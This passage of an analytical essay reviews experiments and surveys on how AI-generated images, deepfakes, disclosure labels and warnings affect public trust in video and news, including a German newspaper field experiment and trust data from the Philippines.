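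Labels on pictures can also change what people believe about items without a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half included six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on the AI-generated images, and a third saw labels with a few missing or on the wrong images.

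The labels helped people reject slightly more of the false claims that had AI-generated images, 85% with a label compared with 82% without. But they also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. People who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true from false, with a d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47, or about one fewer correct answer in a hundred. Their response bias did not change, because the labels shifted doubt from unlabelled posts to labelled ones, whereas warnings make people more doubtful in general.

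People apparently took the label as a verdict on the claim, although it described only the image. A charity may illustrate a true report with an AI-generated picture, and a liar may attach a real photograph of one war to a story about another. Labelling some items can also make people believe unlabelled ones more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews this research, the effect persists even when participants know how the labelling works. However, Altay and Gilardi did not find it with headlines.

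The design of the picture experiment made relying on labels look bad, because half of the AI-generated images accompanied true claims and the label therefore gave no clue to whether a post was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote captions to create more. Those sites mostly collect falsehoods, so the shortage does not show how rare such claims are elsewhere. But if AI-generated images accompany falsehoods more often than photographs do, distrusting labelled posts would improve people's judgement.

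Missing labels are a bigger problem in practice. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes experts had identified. If people take a missing label as a sign of truth, labeling makes the other two thirds more believable. Errors may also weaken trust in the labels. Even among participants who saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed AI-generated images without one, though the question may have suggested this to them.

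Labels can reduce trust in the outlet as well as in the item. The research that LeeYouk and Karahalios review includes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people placed less trust in whoever disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In another study, detailed disclosures in the news led readers to check sources more often but also to trust and subscribe less, even though they said they preferred the detail. News organisations lost less trust when they explained that a generated image protected someone's privacy than when they said it saved money. An outlet that discloses its use of AI therefore loses trust that a competitor can keep by not disclosing, at least until someone finds out.

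LeeYouk and Karahalios tried to make disclosure more rewarding. In their experimental feed, creators credit AI much as a film credits its crew. They can state what they changed and why, attach the original image and mark the altered areas. Each creator's profile shows a record of past disclosures. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They often approved of a disclosure but still distrusted the picture. For an AI-generated image of a world leader, they rated the disclosure 3.5 out of 5 on average and the image's authenticity 1.7. This is sensible, since an honest account of how someone fabricated a picture is a reason to trust that person but not the picture. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said the creator's record influenced how much they trusted a post.

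The study is too small to show how much crediting helps, and it did not compare the credits with an ordinary label. Credits can also be wrong. Nine of 15 creators attached a source image in a task that came without an original, and another creator chose "audio cleanup" for three still pictures.

### Judging whether a measure helps

One formula covers warnings, lessons and labels. Compared with people who did not receive the measure, let G be the fall in the share of false items that people believe, which is the gain, and L the fall in the share of true items they believe, which is the loss. If q is the share of false items in the place where people will use what they have learned, then:

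change in accuracy = q × G − (1 − q) × L

When both G and L are positive, the measure improves accuracy only if q is greater than L / (G + L). For the lesson with example pictures, this threshold is 23% in the main trial and 2% in the replication. For the written tips it is 12% and 33%, and for the game it is 37% and 48%. The large differences between the two studies show how uncertain the estimates are. The political video in Canada lowered belief in true and false news about equally, so its threshold is around 50%, and the video would do more harm than good in any ordinary news feed.

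The value of q has to be the share of items that are false in the real setting, not in the experiment. This can be quite different from the share that are AI-generated. The effect of labels has to be calculated separately for labelled and unlabelled items, because labels can lower belief in one group and raise it in the other. That calculation should use the share of AI-generated items that platforms actually label, because no existing system labels every AI-generated image, even if every such image in an experiment is labelled.

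The threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If believing a false item is k times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the threshold becomes L / (kG + L). Suppose a bank's warning about cloned voices lowers customers' belief in real and fake callers by the same amount. If falling for a fake call is 20 times as harmful as hanging up on a real one, the warning is worthwhile once about 5% of calls claiming to be from the bank are fake, provided customers still remember the warning when the phone rings.

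## Trust in photographs, sound recordings and video

A viewer may reject a video because she distrusts the account that posted it, or because she thinks any video could be a fake. In the second case, she would doubt the same clip just as much on a national broadcaster's website. Only this broader doubt is a loss of trust in video as a kind of evidence. This doubt is hard to measure because people seldom see a recording without also seeing who published it and what it is about.

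### What people doubt once they learn that a clip was fake

For *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) studied 951 people in Germany. Each participant received genuine or deepfake news material as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, which lets viewers look around the scene. Participants rated how credible they found audio-visual media in general and how well they thought they could tell real media from fake. The researchers then told those who had received a deepfake that it was fake, and collected both ratings again.

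Participants who had received fake material found media less credible after learning it was fake, whichever format they had received. Credibility did not change among those who had received genuine material. The drop came between the measurements taken before and after the reveal, so it was caused by learning about the fake rather than by being exposed to it. This fits Levine's truth-default theory.

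Participants' confidence that they could tell real from fake fell more widely, even among those who had received genuine material. Simply taking part in a study about deepfakes may have made them wonder what they had missed elsewhere.

Participants rated their trust in media in general, so the fall in stated trust does not show whether they would reject the next genuine clip. They also gave their second ratings right after hearing that a clip had deceived them, when claiming to trust media as much as before may have felt naive. The experiment had no group who only heard that somebody else had fallen for a fake, so it cannot separate the effect of being deceived from the effect of learning about fakes.

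The researchers also did not test whether the doubt applies regardless of the publisher, which would have required showing the same genuine clip under the names of a trusted outlet and an unknown account. The experiment by Miotto and colleagues comes closer to testing this, since convincing deepfakes reduced the usual advantage of reliable sources.

A false accusation of fakery seems to damage general trust less than a true one. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that calling a genuine recording a deepfake made people doubt the recording but did not directly lower their trust in the media. Participants who believed the recording was a deepfake did tend to trust the media less, but their distrust may have come first. The German participants had more reason for general doubt, because a researcher had just shown them that their own judgement had failed.

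Choi (2026), in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, examined whether doubt about one item carries over to the next. In a two-wave online experiment, people saw fake celebrity news on social media, as text and video, and later saw unrelated fake news. Difficulty judging the earlier items lowered their confidence that they could tell true from false. People with less confidence found the later fakes less credible and were less willing to engage with them. The doubt carried over within a medium, from video to video or from text to text.

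Weikmann and colleagues concluded that format matters little, but they compared only audio, video and 360-degree video, not text. They measured whether a fake in one format does more damage than a fake in another, while Choi measured whether trouble with one medium affects later belief in the same medium. Both results could be true if people think of everything a camera or microphone records as one class of evidence and written text as another.

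Choi's result is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, because the later items were also fake and people were right to believe them less.

The German experiment also gives a reason to question whether lost confidence leads people to doubt media. Participants who received genuine material lost confidence in their judgement but found media as credible as before. People who are unsure of their own judgement may doubt every clip, but they may also rely more on the publisher or carry on as usual.

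### Flaws that viewers can see or hear

People often begin to doubt a video when something in it looks wrong. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) measured how much such flaws reduced credibility in three experiments with American adults. All three used a lesson about viruses by an unknown presenter in front of a neutral background, so viewers could not judge it by a familiar publisher or political party.

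In one experiment, 333 people watched either the original video or a version blurred by a semi-transparent copy of the picture drifting over it. Viewers rated the blurred version 5.8 out of 7 for credibility and the original 6.2, although the presenter's words were identical. Another experiment, with 355 people, tested a fainter blur, a mild echo and a one-second delay in the sound, and none of these made the video significantly less credible than the original.

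In the remaining experiment, the presenter had an AI-generated face, an AI-generated voice or both, and 365 viewers said whether they thought someone had digitally altered the video.

| Version | Altered | Don't know | Not altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Synthetic voice | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% | 18% |

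Credibility fell from 6.18 for the original to 5.64 for the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice. A synthetic face or voice alone did not lower it significantly. The full deepfake therefore kept most of the original's credibility, and its viewers learned as much about viruses as those who watched the other versions.

The top row of the table is more worrying, because fewer than half of the people who watched an untouched recording said it was untouched. The question itself probably caused some of that doubt, as with the Tom Cruise videos. But in all three experiments, viewers who thought the video was altered also found it less credible. The correlation was strongest in the deepfake experiment (−0.40).

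Viewers who judge a video by its visible flaws will reject some genuine footage and accept some fakes. Genuine footage of an explosion or an arrest is often shot on a shaky phone and heavily compressed, so it may look fake. A well-made fake may have no visible flaws. Wegmann and colleagues made their deepfakes in 2023 by animating a portrait only 256 pixels wide, and current generators produce far cleaner images. The researchers recommend teaching people to look for flaws, but warn that a video without visible flaws may still be fake and that viewers should also check its source and context.

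### Whether doubt has grown over the years

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, published a meta-analysis of studies on misinformation made with generative AI. It combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Participants in newer studies were more sceptical of deepfakes and other visual fakes than those in older studies, but found AI-generated text more accurate and credible.

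In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, argue that policymakers' obsession with deepfakes has distracted them from the greater danger of text. They say that public awareness has produced "a useful skepticism" about images, but that people often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth.

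A trend in how credible people find fakes can't show whether the scepticism is useful, because it doesn't show how belief in genuine pictures and videos has changed.

The evidence for the panel's favoured remedy has the same gap. Brief explanations and reminders given before people see misinformation lower its credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. At the upper end, a typical person who received the explanation finds a fake less credible than do about two thirds of those who didn't. This reduction is the gain, G in the formula for judging a measure, but the loss of belief in true items could be anything from zero to just as large. The panel found that labels had only a modest average effect, which varied widely between studies.

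Differences between studies from different years may also not reflect changes in viewers. Each study may be a sound randomised experiment, but the year in which viewers are tested is not randomised. Researchers in different years use different clips, topics, questions and comparison groups, and recruit people in different countries. If early studies used a polished deepfake of a president and later ones used crude clips from a free app, the measured credibility of deepfakes would fall even if viewers had not changed. With only 24 publications, some on text and some on pictures or video, a few unusual studies could skew either trend.

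Publication dates can also mislead. Wegmann and colleagues published their study in March 2026, but their participants watched the videos between May and September 2023. An analysis by year of publication would count these participants as 2026 viewers, although they had never seen the output of a current generator.

Better technology alone could explain the trend for text. Language models write much better than they did a few years ago, so newer fake articles may be more convincing to readers who are no more trusting than before. Better technology can't explain the trend for video in the same way, because it should have made visual fakes more credible, not less. Growing doubt is the natural explanation, unless researchers kept using old or crude clips. Valenzuela and Herasimenka's examples of fakes that people have learned to laugh at are crude, including hands with seven fingers.

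Researchers could get a firmer answer by showing the same genuine and fake clips to a new sample of people each year and asking the same questions. If belief in the genuine clips fell, that would be direct evidence that people had lost trust in video.

In *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) combined 24 deepfake experiments with 20,685 participants in ten countries. They examined whether effects varied with media literacy, the type of comparison group, the topic of the video, and viewers' age, gender and country. They did not examine the year of the study, so their results neither support nor contradict the trend that the IPIE found. The two reviews may also share some experiments, in which case agreement between them would not count as two independent findings.

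Kang and Valadez found that deepfakes heightened viewers' emotions, and that the effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on media literacy. They suggest that critical viewers can limit the harm. An average fall in the credibility of deepfakes could therefore hide large differences between viewers with different levels of media literacy, and the average could change from year to year just because researchers recruited different people.

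The IPIE's trends also don't show that people now find video less convincing than text, since one medium can lose credibility and another gain it without their ranking changing. In *Media Modalities and the Spread of Fake News*, 456 people saw fake news posts about climate change as text alone, text with an image or text with a video. The posts with video seemed more accurate than those with text alone, while adding an image made no significant difference. *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (2024) offers a possible reason, the "realism heuristic", which means that people tend to accept what looks real and so may not suspect a convincing video of a doctor giving false advice.

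### Surveys in Germany and Russia

Surveys reach people outside the laboratory, but their questions often can't support the headlines written about them. The German technology news site heise online reported in October 2026 that AI videos were massively undermining trust in moving images. According to heise online's *Studie* (2026), most Germans fall for deepfakes and therefore want strict labelling rules, and creators are increasingly a news source.

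None of those three findings measures trust in video. People who fall for a deepfake believe it, and a demand for labels shows worry. The rise of creators fits poorly with a massive loss of trust if people are getting their news from the creators' videos. A survey would also need to have asked the same question earlier, and to rule out other causes, to support the word "undermining".

More detailed Russian figures come from *Девятый вал дипфейков*, a survey by the state-owned pollster VCIOM (ВЦИОМ). АПН's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* (September 2026) reported that 46% of Russians no longer believed what they saw on the internet. Of internet users, 55% knew they had come across deepfakes and another 18% thought they might have. Only 28% were prepared to cut down on social media and messaging apps.

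АПН's headline describes the 46% as people who have stopped believing online video, but its text refers to everything they see online, including photographs and written posts. The wording "no longer" is also a problem because it relies on people's memory of how much they used to believe. Someone who was always wary may agree with the statement just to express distrust. Finding out how many people had changed their minds would require asking the same question in successive years.

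Татар-информ's *Почти половина россиян не может отличить контент ИИ от реальности* (2026) reported in July that 46% of Russians said they could not tell real images, audio and video from AI-generated material. Some of them may therefore doubt everything, while others may go on believing what they see.

Reported encounters are also a poor measure of exposure. Ведомости's *Больше половины россиян видят в дипфейках реальную угрозу* (2026) reports that one in three social media users say they encounter deepfakes at least weekly. That figure omits fakes that went unnoticed, so it may be a better guide to how much deepfakes strain trust than to the number of fakes.

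More people say they have stopped believing (46%) than say they would use social media less (28%), so stated trust doesn't match behaviour, or at least intended behaviour. This doesn't prove that the doubters are insincere, because a person can distrust every video in a messaging app and still need the app to talk to her sister.

VCIOM also found, in *Доверие в цифровую эпоху*, that Russians trust one another more than they did twenty years ago, and that the generations who grew up with digital technology are especially trusting. This is some evidence against the prediction that trust will decline generally. However, most of those twenty years passed before deepfakes existed, and trust between people might have risen further without them.

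### How people can believe more fakes and trust video less

In early March 2026, days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. It was one of hundreds of AI-generated videos on X during the conflict. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that tens of thousands of people watched it. Araud had surely heard of deepfakes, but knowing about fakes in general did not help him recognize one that showed what people expected to see.

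Familiarity may make a fake more believable. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a study of 8,070 people in the United States, China and six South-East Asian countries. Participants watched viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. Those who had already seen a clip on social media were more likely to believe its claim, such as Kardashian's supposed admission to manipulating people online for money. The researchers attribute this to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly because familiar information is easier to process. The effect was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media, and higher cognitive ability did not protect them.

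The title says that repeated exposure makes people believe, but the researchers only compared people who had already seen the clips with people who had not. A person who already thinks Kardashian is manipulative may follow the accounts that post such clips, or may wrongly remember having seen this one. To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see new deepfakes either once or several times.

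Even if repetition does have this effect, it doesn't contradict the German experiment. The German participants learned that a clip had deceived them, which can lower trust in media generally. People who scroll past a viral fake may never learn that it is fake, and they can come to believe it more each time they see it. A platform with many fakes would have both effects at once, sometimes on the same person.

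The viewers of the virus lesson also held both attitudes. More than half of those who watched the original recording would not say that it was unaltered, yet they rated its credibility 6.18 out of 7 on average. When people are asked whether a video might be altered, they think about what technology can do. When they judge its message, they seem to give more weight to whether it makes sense. People who express doubt about online video in a survey may therefore still believe a deepfake that fits what they already expect.

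Better fakes can also make people believe fewer genuine clips and more fake ones without making them more suspicious. Suppose people believe 85% of genuine clips and 30% of fakes. Generators then improve until the two look more alike, and people believe 70% of genuine clips and 45% of fakes. Discrimination (d′) has dropped from 1.56 to 0.65, but response bias has hardly moved, from −0.26 to −0.20. If 5% of all clips are fake, the share of clips that people believe has fallen from 82% to 69%. A survey would show less trust in video, even though people now believe fakes 50% more often.

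Even if viewers become harder to fool, as the IPIE's trend suggests, they may believe more fakes in total if fakes become more common. A viewer who believes half of the ten fakes in a feed of 1,000 clips is fooled five times, but if the feed contains 100 fakes, a viewer who believes only 30% of them is fooled 30 times. Those fakes need not all come from AI, since most visual disinformation now in circulation requires no advanced technology, according to research cited in *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025). A genuine video of one war with a caption about another can mislead people just as well, and when they find out, they may well blame video in general rather than the caption.

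## Trust in news: individual outlets and news in general

One of the first experiments on deepfakes and trust in news used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Halfway through, the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele supplying the voice. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who study political communication, described the experiment in 2020 on the political science site Good Authority. They randomly divided 2,005 British adults into three groups. One group saw only the four-second insult, another saw the first 26 seconds, which also ended before Peele appeared, and the third saw the whole video, including the reveal and a warning about deepfakes.

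When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, 16% of participants across the three groups said he had, 33% did not know and 51% said he had not. People who watched a shortened version were no more likely to be fooled than those who watched the full one, but they were more likely to be unsure (about 36% compared with 27.5%). Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less than the others did, even after Vaccari and Chadwick accounted for each person's trust in it before watching.

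Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that deepfakes erode trust in the media, but random assignment supports only half of that argument. People were randomly assigned to different versions, so the shortened versions caused the extra uncertainty. Uncertainty itself was not randomly assigned, so the experiment can't establish that it lowered trust in news on social media. Those who answered "don't know" may be more cautious in general or know less about American politics, and either could also make them warier of that news.

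The effect on trust in news on social media was also tiny. The deceptive, shortened versions raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of 0.015 points through uncertainty. Directly comparing people who saw a deceptive version with those who saw the full video, regardless of how unsure they felt, gives a difference of about 0.01 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07.

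That doesn't prove deepfakes are harmless, because every participant watched one, and all three versions might have lowered trust by the same amount. The full video also ended with a warning. Vaccari and Chadwick asked only about news on social media, although they end their account for Good Authority by worrying about "distrust of news sources" in general. Someone who stops believing clips on Facebook may trust her newspaper less, more, or as much as before.

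### General trust and brand trust in 2026

Only 37% of adults surveyed in 48 markets agreed that they could trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the series began in 2015, according to Chua (2026) in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*. YouGov questioned more than 97,000 people online for the survey, which was part of the 2026 *Digital News Report*, the annual report of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. General trust in news fell in 29 of the markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* (2026), so it held steady or rose in the other 19.

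The *Digital News Report* also found that concern about what is real and fake online had risen four points to 62%. Trust in the brands people use most held up better than trust in news as a whole. If fakes were making people doubt all news equally, trust in those brands should have fallen just as much.

The Philippines had the steepest fall of all, from 38% to 28% in a single year. With 2,021 respondents in 2026, and assuming a similar number the year before, the margin of error on that change is about three points, so the fall is real. Chua, who has written the report's Philippine profile since 2020, gives figures that show what changed alongside it:

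| Filipino respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust most news most of the time | 38% | 28% |
| Concerned about what is real and fake online | 67% | 66% |
| Very or extremely interested in news | 49% | 43% |
| Often or sometimes avoid news | 48% | 51% |
| Get news weekly from social media and video networks | 66% | 70% |
| Get news weekly from television | 46% | 42% |
| Get news weekly from news websites and apps | 50% | 42% |

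Trust in individual outlets hardly changed. Most of the outlets in the survey gained or lost no more than about three points over the year, and their scores clustered between the high 50s and the mid-60s. Most people who rated a named outlet still called it trustworthy, even though the headline figure alone would suggest that Filipinos had stopped believing their newspapers and broadcasters.

Despite this stability, most of the brands have slowly lost between three and ten points since the survey first measured them. A steady average can also hide opposite movements. In a country as politically divided as the Philippines, government supporters could come to trust an outlet more while opponents trust it less, leaving its score unchanged.

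Filipinos have kept most of their stated trust in established outlets but use them less, which is not what the reallocation view predicts. They are turning towards the sources they trust least, including social media (19% trust news there) and AI chatbots (15% trust their answers). Two thirds get some news from creators or influencers, though respondents often counted well-known journalists among them. About as many called creators more trustworthy than traditional news brands (22%) as less trustworthy (21%). Chua thinks creators appeal to people mainly because they are entertaining, relatable, up to date and easy to understand.

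### How average trust can fall when no source loses any

The move to platforms can itself lower general trust through a composition effect, even if people trust each kind of source as much as before. Suppose 60% of people trust the news they get from established outlets and 25% trust the news they get from platforms. If established outlets supply 70% of the news people see and platforms supply the rest, average trust is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 25 = 49.5%. If the established outlets' share drops to 50%, average trust falls by seven points, to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 25 = 42.5%.

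In practice, the mix of sources and the trust in each usually change together. Let w be the share of news from established outlets, e the trust in those outlets and p the trust in platforms. The change in the average then splits into three parts:

change in average trust = Δw × (e − p) + w × Δe + (1 − w) × Δp

Δ is the change between two surveys, and each letter without a Δ is its average across the two surveys. The first part is the composition effect, and the other two are changes in trust itself. In the example, the composition effect is −0.2 × 35 = −7 points and the other parts are zero.

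In the Philippines, weekly use also fell for radio, from 17% to 14%, and for print, from 13% to 10%. If each type of source a person uses weekly counts once, social media and video networks made up 34% of news use in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust is about 60% in established brands and 19% in social media, so by this rough calculation the shift could explain two points of the ten-point fall in general trust.

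The calculation counts a daily hour on Facebook and a weekly glance at a newspaper equally, so it could easily miss a larger shift in the time people spend on each. The wording of the survey question could also magnify a small shift, because it asks whether people can trust *most* news. For example, if a woman trusts her newspaper but distrusts her feed, and the feed grows from 45% to 55% of the news she sees, she may switch from agreeing to disagreeing without changing her mind about either.

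Even so, Filipinos don't seem to answer the general question by averaging their trust in the sources they use. The calculated average for 2026 is 44%, far above the 28% who said they could trust most news. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions about brands and about news in general differ. But the gap fits what Daniller and colleagues found in the United States, where vague questions drew more distrust than specific ones. Answers about news in general may partly reflect what people think of politics, other people's news or the state of the country.

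### How much of the fall the survey can attribute to AI

AI may have caused none of the fall or a substantial share of it, and the survey can't show which. Different people answer the same questions each year, so the results show that trust fell but not why. Isolating AI's effect would require knowing how many fakes people had encountered, how much they had heard about fakes, and how their trust would have changed without AI.

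The steady spread of synthetic media is unlikely to explain the changes in general trust in news in the Philippines by itself. Trust rose from 27% in 2020 to 38% in 2025, as image and video generators went from novelties to everyday tools, and then fell ten points in a year. A steadily growing cause could explain both the rise and the fall only if something else pushed trust up at first. A sudden increase in alarm doesn't explain the fall either, because worry about fakes stayed almost level while trust dropped.

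Politics is a better candidate for explaining the fall in trust. In the countries where trust fell most, the *Digital News Report* points to unstable politics, divisive elections, attacks on the press and a noisier mix of competing sources. Chua describes most of these conditions in the Philippines, including lawsuits against journalists, online harassment and killings. Trust there also varies with income, with 43% of high-income Filipinos trusting most news compared with 23% of those with low incomes.

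AI may still have contributed to the fall in trust in news, because synthetic media add to the unreliable content people see, and politicians who attack the press can cite the existence of fakes to discredit it. If trust fell furthest in the countries where exposure to fakes had grown most, after allowing for elections and attacks on the press, AI would look more like a cause. This comparison would need records of what people had seen, not their memories of it.

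### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

A German field experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to think about AI images and then recording what they did. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between February 25 and March 9, 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a short quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up window to 1% of website visitors. In all, 17,199 people took part.

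Participants were randomly assigned one of two quizzes. In the AI quiz, they saw three pairs of news pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. In the comparison quiz, they saw three pairs of real photographs and had to say in which countries they were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at similar pictures and answering the newspaper's questions, but only the first group had to tell real images from fake ones.

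The AI quiz was very hard. Participants answered 28% of its questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and more than a third got all three wrong. In the comparison quiz, 88% of the answers were correct.

Afterwards, people who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, or about 0.22 points on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 6. The question may have raised concern in both groups, because everyone read that disinformation is now easy to create and deceptively realistic before rating how problematic they found this.

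Stated trust, rated from 0 to 3, fell for all six outlets and platforms. The table compares the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* with the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild* and three social media platforms. The last two columns show each fall as a fraction of the spread of people's answers and as a fraction of the comparison group's score.

| Source | Trust in comparison group | Fall after AI quiz | Fall in standard deviations | Fall as share of trust |
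|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| *Bild* | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 | 12% |

All of these declines are small. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s is equivalent to two in every 100 readers lowering their rating by one step. Whether the paper did better than the platforms depends on the measure. In standard deviations, it lost about as much trust as X did, which counts against the reallocation view. But X lost a far larger share of its initial trust. The scale limits both comparisons, because scores near the top can hardly rise and scores near the bottom can hardly fall.

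An earlier version of the study, by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly twice the typical figure in the table. The two figures are compatible because people's average ratings across all six sources vary less than their ratings of any one source, so a fall of similar size in points is larger in standard deviations. The average fell by 0.037 points and has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the fall is 0.09 standard deviations.

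### Readers trusted the paper slightly less and used it more

Campante and colleagues linked the survey answers of about 6,000 participants, who had consented to tracking, to records of their activity on the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version made 0.11 more visits a day than the comparison group, which averaged 4.7. That is an increase of about 2.5%, or one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 5%.

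The increase soon faded. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price 2025), a summary for a publishers' trade body, reports that it lasted more than two weeks. But when Campante and colleagues divided the time after the quiz into five-day blocks, only the first block showed a statistically significant increase. The later estimates were still positive but shrank steadily, and each could be due to chance.

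The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the experiment, roughly 3% of the people who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the comparison group. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, or about 35 people out of some 3,000 in each group, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 2.1 points. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping subscribers at the quiz group's rate would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

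It is odd that a four-minute quiz would affect cancellations months after its effect on visits had faded. The gap between the groups was 0.4 points after two months, 0.7 after three and 0.8 after four, roughly consistent with the quiz reducing cancellations by about a third every month. Perhaps a few wavering readers decided early that the paper was worth keeping and did not reconsider. With so few cancellations, chance may also have made the effect look larger than it was.

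These results are more credible because the researchers named their outcomes in advance. The registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists beliefs about trust and misinformation, readers' preference for subscribing, and later browsing and subscriptions. It does not specify the period over which browsing and subscriptions would be measured. The AI quiz did not change one planned outcome, how much people said they would pay for a subscription.

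Stated trust therefore fell a little, stated willingness to pay stayed the same, and behavioural trust rose, at least as measured by visits and subscriptions. From a survey alone, the quiz would have seemed to hurt the newspaper. Campante and colleagues explain the contrast with an economic model in which a reliable paper can gain readers even as trust in it falls, provided the alternatives get worse faster.

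They also tested more mundane explanations for the extra visits. The visits did not come through social media or go to other surveys on the site, and people who had taken the AI quiz did not read more articles about AI. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to bring readers back either, because members of the comparison group who found their quiz hard behaved like those who found it easy. That comparison is weak, since very few people found the country quiz as hard as most people found the AI quiz.

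One explanation not yet ruled out is that, by running the quiz itself, the newspaper showed readers that its staff understood the problem and took it seriously. The same three pairs of pictures might raise just as much concern on TikTok or in a school lesson without leading anyone to turn to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

The records also cover only one newspaper's pages, so they can't show whether readers spent less time on Instagram or X, or visited other reliable outlets more. Readers may have visited the paper a little more while using social media as much as before, so it would be premature to say they shifted their reliance from weak sources to a strong one.

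### Which readers and which fakes the result covers

Few newspapers have an audience like this one. Of the 17,199 participants, 94% were subscribers and about half were at least 60 years old. The comparison group's average trust in the paper was 2.91 out of 3, so at least 91% gave it the highest score. These readers already had a source they believed and paid for, and they could turn to it when the quiz unsettled them. A person with no such source may react to the same doubt by avoiding news altogether. About half of Filipinos say they avoid news at least sometimes.

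The extra visits came from people who already read the paper heavily. Their daily visits rose by 0.26 from an average of 11.5, while the estimated change for light readers was almost exactly zero. But light readers visited only about once every three days, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a few percent among them. It therefore doesn't show whether awareness of AI fakes brings in new readers.

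Price reports that readers who struggled most with the quiz responded most strongly, visiting 4% more often over the first few days, and that they didn't lose confidence in the paper. That would make sense if people turn to a newspaper because they can no longer trust what they see. However, difficulty with the quiz was not randomly assigned. Campante and colleagues report that visits rose by 0.12 a day among people who found it hard and by 0.02 among those who did not, a difference well within the margin of error.

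The quiz was also closer to a warning than a deception. Participants knew that they were looking for AI-generated pictures and learned how poorly they could tell them from real ones. Price describes the result as an effect of "exposure to AI-driven misinformation", but nobody had tried to make the participants believe a false story. The German participants whom Weikmann and colleagues deceived rated media as less credible once they learned of the deception, but nobody tracked which news sites they visited afterwards.

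The result might be quite different if the trusted outlet itself published a fake. A reader who learns that AI can fake a photograph of a flood has a reason to value an editor who checks photographs. That reason disappears if the editor then publishes a fake one. The quiz presented the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as careful, so the experiment can't show how much trust an outlet loses by publishing a fake.

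By February 2026, the effect on attitudes seemed to have disappeared. Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference between the groups in concern about misinformation or in trust in any of the six sources. This is good evidence that the effect on concern had faded, because the margin of error excludes a rise close to the original one. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because the sample was too small to detect falls of the original size for ARD and ZDF, *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok or X. The average rating of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was 2.997 out of 3, so respondents were even more devoted to the paper than the original participants.

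A second, larger experiment with the same newspaper tests a more helpful kind of message. According to its trial registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, it ran from September 12 to October 1, 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers. One group received an email linking to an article that teaches readers to spot deepfake videos and includes a quiz, another received a link to a comparable article on a different topic, and a third received no email. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of hearing from the newspaper. The planned outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so the experiment measures readers' behavior more directly than their beliefs.

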